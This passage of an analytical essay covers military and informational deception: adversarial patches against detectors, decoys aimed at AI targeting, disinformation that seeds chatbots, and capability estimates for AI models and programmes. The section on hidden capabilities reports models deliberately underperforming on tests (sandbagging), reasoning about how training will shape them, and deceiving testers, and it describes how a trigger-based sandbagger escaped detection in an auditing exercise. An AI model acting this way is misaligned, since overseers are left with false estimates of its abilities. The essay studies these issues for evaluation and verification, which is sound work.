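In this formula, p is the pattern and x is a photograph of the target. The term t is a random change to the pattern, such as a rotation, a different size or dimmer light, and ⊕ means pasting the changed pattern onto the target in the photograph. The value c is the detector's confidence that the target is there, and E is the average over many photographs and random changes. The computer works out how each dot of the pattern affects c, adjusts all the dots slightly to lower c, and repeats this thousands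 of times. Averaging is necessary because a pattern tuned to a single photograph tends to fail once the camera moves.

This is a simplified form of the objective in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Other designers also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also penalises colours far from standard military greens, yellows and greys, so that the pattern works as ordinary camouflage too.

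Patches work best at short range. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone in a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a pedestrian wearing a patch on A4 paper. The detector identified the pedestrian with more than 90 per cent confidence when the paper was blank, and failed completely when it carried the patch. Yan, Hu and colleagues reported high success rates in their pedestrian study, in which volunteers wore patches 24 centimetres square, but the cameras were at most 1.5 metres away and no more than 30 degrees off centre. Those conditions are closer to a doorway camera's than to a military drone's.

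Results from the air are much weaker. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) stuck printed decals on two model cars and photographed them from distances equivalent to heights of about 21 to 49 metres. In 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, the decal never stopped the detector from finding the car. A sample that small is compatible with a true success rate for the decals of up to 13 per cent, and the researchers make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

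In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues against a system that labels every pixel of an image, the patch succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres and 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. At the greater height the camera can no longer resolve the pattern's finer detail, which may explain the drop. The patch never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. The researchers also tried control decals of the same size. Against detectors, between half and nine tenths of the patch's apparent success came from having something on the vehicle, so attack success rates measured without such a control are hard to trust.

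Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report stronger results for real cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres. Printed patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. The detector may also still find a car at lower confidence. The most useful finding is that strips laid around a car worked best in digital tests, while roof patches worked best outdoors, probably because the roof patches stayed in place relative to the car.

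An attacker also has to know which detector the enemy uses. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable hull pattern for uncrewed boats. When the designers had full knowledge of the camera's detector, the pattern hid the boat in 6 of 33 images for a small model and 8 of 35 for a large one. Against a different type of detector, which they had not used in the design, it worked in only 5 to 8 per cent of images. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. The pattern never made a hostile boat look like a harmless one, and the boat still appeared on radar, so the mismatch between radar and camera would raise an alarm. This is an example of Jones's lemma, because the attacker controlled only one of the defender's channels.

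Software can also counter adversarial patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 photographs of printed patches taken from 3, 6 and 9 metres. Two existing defences removed the patches' effect, although a third sometimes mistook people for patches. Commercial products can also be harder to attack than laboratory models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found attacks that always worked on one function of one commercial car system, but most did not carry over to others. Many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a single early detection defeats an attempt to hide the sign.

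### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known case of wartime deception against machine vision relied on car tyres rather than a calculated pattern. In late summer 2023, satellite photographs showed tyres covering the wings of Tu-95 bombers at Engels, an air base in southern Russia that Ukrainian drones had attacked. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might confuse missiles that find a target by matching an infrared image against stored pictures. Ukraine had recently acquired missiles with infrared imaging seekers. The article also said nobody knew whether the tyres worked.

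A year later Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told a panel that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented her remark as official confirmation of Russia's motive, but her quoted words don't confirm it. She called it a "classic unclassified example" and named neither Russia nor any missile that had missed.

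Russia has certainly put tyres on some of its aircraft, but it has not explained why, as SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out. Their purpose is a reasonable inference, and their effect is unknown. They failed to protect bombers from small drones in Operation Spiderweb, but the theory concerns missiles, which are a different threat.

Moore's main point was that if a military takes six months to label new pictures and retrain its model, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, probably to draw missiles towards them. Paint and old tyres are cheap, and using them requires no knowledge of the detector's code.

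### Deceiving systems that recommend military action

The image detector is often only the first stage of a military decision aid, which may combine drone video, radar and radio intercepts into a list of enemy positions, rank them by importance and recommend which to strike. An opponent who learns that the system ranks rocket launchers highest can build decoys with the right heat and radio signals and put them where he wants the shells to fall. The commander who sees the recommendation may not know how weak the evidence for it is. This is reflexive control of a victim who relies on software for part of his reasoning. If the decoys are near homes, the strike may kill civilians, and Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) notes that the deceiver's legal responsibility in such a case is poorly defined.

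China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treats such systems as targets. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes what Chinese writers call "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025, *PLA Daily* described this as simultaneous attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. To corrupt the data, troops would use coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar and heat signature of another, or slip false examples into the enemy's training data. To attack algorithms, they would use inputs that exploit a model's weak points and cause it to run fruitless searches. To exhaust computing power, they would strike data centres and flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise.

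Defense One also describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in Inner Mongolia, in which the Red side set out decoy guns and simulated the signatures of real units. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at these false targets, gave away its positions and lost more than half of its fire units. The winning commander gave this explanation, and an exercise doesn't show that the same trick would work on an American system. The PLA's worries about its officers are perhaps better evidence that it takes the problem seriously. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on AI and recommended war games in which they practise overruling bad advice.

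Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI will help the side that hides more than the side that seeks. They reason that the deceiver has complete data on his own forces and can model exactly how they look to a sensor, while his opponent has to learn from noisy and possibly false observations. The deceiver can then produce convincing sensor signatures with generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves against the other. He can also mix false signals into real traffic to deny his opponent the genuine examples needed to train a fake-detector. Software that merges reports from many sensors has to use approximations, and the deceiver could exploit the wrong answers these sometimes give. Geist and Blumenthal call a system that automates all this a "fog of war machine".

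American officers took the opposing view as early as the 1990s, when they predicted that they would soon be able to find and track anything moving on the earth's surface. Sensors have since become much cheaper and more numerous. By Jones's lemma, this should make deception harder, because the deceiver has to fake a column's heat, noise, radio traffic and tracks consistently for satellites and drones at once.

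Geist and Blumenthal describe a possibility, not a working machine. Since they wrote, the boat and aerial tests have shown how easily a deception aimed at one sensor can fail, which is evidence in the observers' favor. The war in Ukraine suggests that better sensors help most with finding large forces and least with working out what those forces are for. Ukraine's troops in Sumy and Russia's on the Ukrainian border were both visible, but in each case someone misread their purpose. Small forces can still escape notice, as the drones in the lorries did.

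The argument also matters for nuclear weapons. Geist and Blumenthal expected better deception to make states more nervous because none could be sure what its rivals were hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Geist for a more reassuring consequence. If AI helps a country hide its missiles, an enemy can't count on destroying them all in a first strike, and deterrence may hold. Both effects could occur together.

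### From active measures to AI-assisted disinformation

Soviet regulations listed disinformation as a part of maskirovka, but AI-assisted propaganda more closely resembles active measures, the covert political operations in which the KGB and its allies used forgeries and planted stories. Battlefield maskirovka had to deceive a few commanders only until the attack, usually to protect a real force, while an active measure targets a foreign public, can run for years and has to hide only its author. The hardest part is getting a trusted outlet to repeat the story.

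The campaign to blame the United States for AIDS shows how slowly Soviet disinformation could spread. In July 1983 an Indian newspaper, the *Patriot*, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the virus came from an American military laboratory. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025) traces the story from there into the press of Africa and South America. In 1986 two East German scientists published a supposed proof, and in 1987 the American network CBS mentioned the claim in a broadcast. Meier calls this information laundering, because each repetition hid the story's origin and could add to its credibility. The campaign needed a cooperative newspaper and scientists willing to put their names to the claim, and it took about four years to reach American television.

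The output and reach of disinformation are fairly easy to trace, but its persuasive effect is not. In a 2005 survey of 500 African Americans by Bogart and Thorburn, more than a quarter believed that a government laboratory had produced AIDS, a claim the KGB had spread. Many of them had reasons for suspicion unrelated to the KGB, such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

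AI helps most with producing material. Meier notes that a typed prompt can replace a photographer or a staged scene, and can remove the need to reuse old pictures, which can expose an operation. Software can also produce images in very large numbers. Distributing the material still takes people. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but they also ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

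Some of the Russian claims drew official denials, which is evidence that they spread widely but not that the public believed them. The Iranian campaign's AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention, even though they were easy to produce. Both campaigns depended on the kind of intermediary that the *Patriot* had been in 1983.

The "Pravda" network may be trying to use chatbots as an intermediary. It consists of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and have few readers. The group inferred from the sites' design that the real audience might be the software that gathers text for AI models.

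Two audits from 2025 disagree about the effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, collected 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5 per cent repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, mostly on obscure questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and had not been successfully manipulated.

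The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard included prompts that assumed a false story was true and others that imitated someone trying to spread it. The two explanations overlap, because a network that publishes millions of pages will often be the first to write about an obscure claim. Both audits tested models from 2025 with questions the researchers wrote, and neither measured how often ordinary users ask such questions or whether they believe the answers.

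## Hidden capabilities in AI models and AI programmes, 2024–2026

Three parties could mislead outsiders about what AI can do. A model might do worse in a test than in use. A company might keep its best model secret or train a model to fail an inspector's test. A rival state might conceal a whole programme, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. In each case, outsiders need a capability estimate, which is a judgement of what the model or programme can do.

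### Models that underperform

Sandbagging is when an AI model deliberately underperforms on a test, either on its own or at its developer's direction. It matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide what safeguards a model needs. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Without it, a sandbagging model would have to underperform everywhere or depend on a fixed trigger.

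In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a model could underperform selectively when instructed to. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, but answered correctly under control instructions. In another experiment described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. The researchers had not instructed it to underperform, although they had supplied both its goal and its reason for doing so.

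Commercial models have since behaved similarly in tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that would serve a long-term goal. (A system card is a developer's published report of a model's test results.) GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, and the goals testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected the results.

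In October 2026, Apollo researchers Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later training. They noticed this in transcripts of routine tests that did not mention training or future models. The finding worries them because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developer's, and the researchers did not report that it hid an ability. Their best guess is that this reasoning came from earlier training, in which the model had learned to reason at length about what would earn a reward.

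### An exercise in finding sandbaggers

In some of these cases the model's written reasoning revealed what it was doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers had no such help. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which showed their full ability only when the input contained a hidden trigger. One underperformed on many subjects and the other only on hacking challenges. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to attract suspicion. A "blue team" of testers then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been made.

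In the first round the testers had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and use probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, the sandbagger that failed only at hacking. They also flagged all three harmless models, each with more than 90 per cent confidence. The only model they confidently declared fit to deploy was the other sandbagger. They missed it because its wrong answers closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. The probes did point to deception in one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them, so the testers gave them little weight.

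For the second round, the testers had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability of the sandbagger they had missed. They also cleared one harmless model. But they lowered their suspicion of the sandbagger they had already caught, and finished with two correct answers out of five. Later analysis found that training that sandbagger on a hacking challenge would probably have exposed it, but the testers had run out of time to do this.

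The exercise used one team of testers and ten models, including one or more from a practice round, so it cannot give a general detection rate. The red team had also directly trained models to sandbag, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be easier to catch if it wrote those reasons down, or harder if it resisted the extra training. The testers knew that some of the models might be sandbagging and, like Angleton at the CIA, found signs of deception where there was none.

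### How much a low score proves

An illustrative calculation shows how far hiding an ability weakens a test. Suppose testers examine 2,000 models, of which 200 (10 per cent) have a dangerous ability. Models with the ability score low by accident 5 per cent of the time, and models without it score low 95 per cent of the time. The chance that a low-scoring model has the ability is the number of low-scoring models with the ability divided by the total number of low-scoring models.

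If no model hides its ability, 10 able models and 1,710 unable ones score low, so the chance that a low-scoring model is able is 0.6 per cent. If half of the able models always hide their ability, 100 able models score low by hiding it and 5 by accident, and the chance rises to 5.8 per cent, about ten times as high.

Testers can reduce it again through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose this works on 80 of the 100 hiders, so that 76 now score high and 4 still score low by accident. The low scorers then include 29 able models, made up of those 4, the 20 hiders on which elicitation fails, and the 5 able models that had already scored low by accident.

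| Situation | Able models scoring low | All models scoring low | Chance that a low scorer is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| No able model hides | 10 | 1,720 | 0.6% |
| Half hide | 105 | 1,815 | 5.8% |
| Half hide, and elicitation works on 80% of them | 29 | 1,739 | 1.7% |
| All hide | 200 | 1,910 | 10.5% |

If every capable model hides its ability, the chance that a low-scoring model is capable is slightly above the testers' starting estimate of 10 per cent, so a low score gives no reassurance. The value of a low score therefore depends heavily on the share of capable models that hide, which nobody knows for real models.

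Elicitation is also better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it, because in the British exercise further training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging. Suppose it raises the scores of one in 20 of the low-scoring models that lack the ability, or about 86. Then 162 models improve sharply, and fewer than half of them had been hiding anything. A developer choosing safeguards could reasonably treat all 162 as dangerous, since a little training was enough to make them so, but an investigator could not tell from the improvement alone which ones had been sandbagging.

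### Whether a model can deceive

Calling a low score "deception" assumes that the model believes one thing and aims to make the tester believe another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025) that researchers lack the examples needed to test a deception detector, because they cannot confidently label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest. A false answer might be a mistake, a role the model is playing or obedience to an instruction. OpenAI had the same difficulty with models that reason at length about how they are being graded. Some of this reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in a test. A model could also recognise a safety test but misjudge which behaviour the testers wanted.

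Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to the animals. This criticism applies more to the report on GLM-5.3, which relies on passages selected from transcripts, than to the mathematics experiment. The experiment is stronger evidence because it compared scores with and without the warning, but it also does not show what the model wanted, if anything.

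The reply is that concealment, whatever its cause, can defeat a test. A developer who tries to delete a dangerous ability may only suppress it, and Taylor and colleagues list this among the ways sandbagging could arise by accident. Such a model has no plan to mislead anyone, but its low score is just as wrong, and the arithmetic above applies unchanged. This reply seems right for someone reading the score, but the cause matters when testers choose a remedy, since they will probably find it easier to elicit the ability from a model that merely follows a trained habit than from one that adapts to elicitation.

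### Estimating what companies and states have

Outsiders judging a whole AI programme usually begin with its hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group's data-centre directory, estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The analysts work out when each building began operating by checking satellite photographs for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in an image. They estimate the power supply from the cooling equipment, then computing capacity from the power and the likely type of chip. They put the site's capacity as of November 2026 at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using 170 megawatts, up from about half that in May.

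This resembles Inlow's method in the missile gap debate, since a large programme needs supporting works that are hard to hide. Huawei could run fans over empty halls as a decoy, but that would be expensive. The bigger weakness is that photographs cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Supply chains provide another check. Epoch AI also estimated Huawei's chip production from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This upper limit is useful even if the analysts have missed much of the smuggling. But it excludes finished foreign chips, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China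 through Malaysia.

Estimates of what companies do with their chips have proved less reliable. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. These models included some of the company's most advanced (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

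Overestimating the compute used to train Claude also meant overestimating the compute needed to build such a model. At the peak speed Epoch AI gives for Horinger, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week, but training is well below peak speed, so several weeks is more realistic. Huawei would still need Anthropic's algorithms or equally good ones, which can't be seen in satellite images.

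Better figures on training would not settle the matter either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. The difference came from later training, which the first-stage measure does not capture.

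Outsiders who judge a company only by its released models can also underestimate its ability, because its best model may be one that nobody outside the company has used.

None of this is evidence of deception. AI companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. When OpenAI published some of its own in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). People who estimated Claude's training from outside knew that they were guessing. Ordinary secrecy leaves outsiders aware that they lack information, whereas a deceiver tries to make them believe something false, for example by falsifying records or training a model to fail a government's test. The Soviet Union did both with its missiles. It kept secret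 its decision to deploy very few, and Khrushchev falsely claimed that they were being mass-produced.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

An agreement to slow or limit AI development would need checks that work even if a party has a reason to cheat. Many proposals start from computing power, which Anthropic called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Inspectors could count chips using sales and customs records, watch and visit data centres, audit training runs and take reports from staff.

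In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) detail how an audit of training runs might work inside a company. For every job on its chips, the company would log the owner, the type of chip, the time the job ran, and the code and data it used. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that do not, and estimate how many chips were idle. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those said not to improve capabilities. An outside auditor would then verify the report.

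Dean and Larsen don't think this basic scheme could withstand a company determined to cheat. The company could rent chips elsewhere, or mislabel research that improves its models. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures, but this is a reasoned estimate for a proposal, not a measured result.

Biopreparat is a hard test for such checks because it combined several ways of hiding weapons work, including a civilian business, standby capacity and clean-ups before visits.

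| Check | Biopreparat's methods it could catch | Methods it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Spare capacity, because idle chips count too | A civilian business that gives a good reason to buy them |
| Watching and visiting data centres | Equipment too large for its stated purpose | Clean-ups before a visit, and closed military sites |
| Auditing training runs | Forbidden work under a civilian label, and clean-ups, if nobody can alter the logs | Work at sites that keep no logs or are closed to auditors |
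| Reports from staff | False explanations from managers, and the existence of closed sites | Work whose purpose the staff themselves misunderstand |

Civilian cover would be the hardest to deal with. Visitors to Biopreparat could at least see that the fermenters were too big for the stated research, but a data centre that serves chatbot customers may look exactly like one that trains a forbidden model, and its owner can switch between the two uses without moving any equipment. This is why the logs matter so much, and it also makes chips in ordinary commercial use a kind of spare capacity, much like the plant at Stepnogorsk.

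Longer access would help against clean-ups and time-wasting. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place outside evaluators within the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A state would be far less likely to admit resident evaluators to a military site, so verifying an agreement there might depend on someone like Pasechnik, who knew the purpose of the work and was willing to report it. He did not defect until some 15 years after Biopreparat was founded.

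Anthropic's disclosure about training has also raised doubts about counting chips at all. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that if leading models need so little computation, clusters too small for anyone to monitor could soon become dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models and that the strongest might have used more. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. A lower threshold would cover more of the models that matter, but inspectors would also have to watch many more places where someone could train one.
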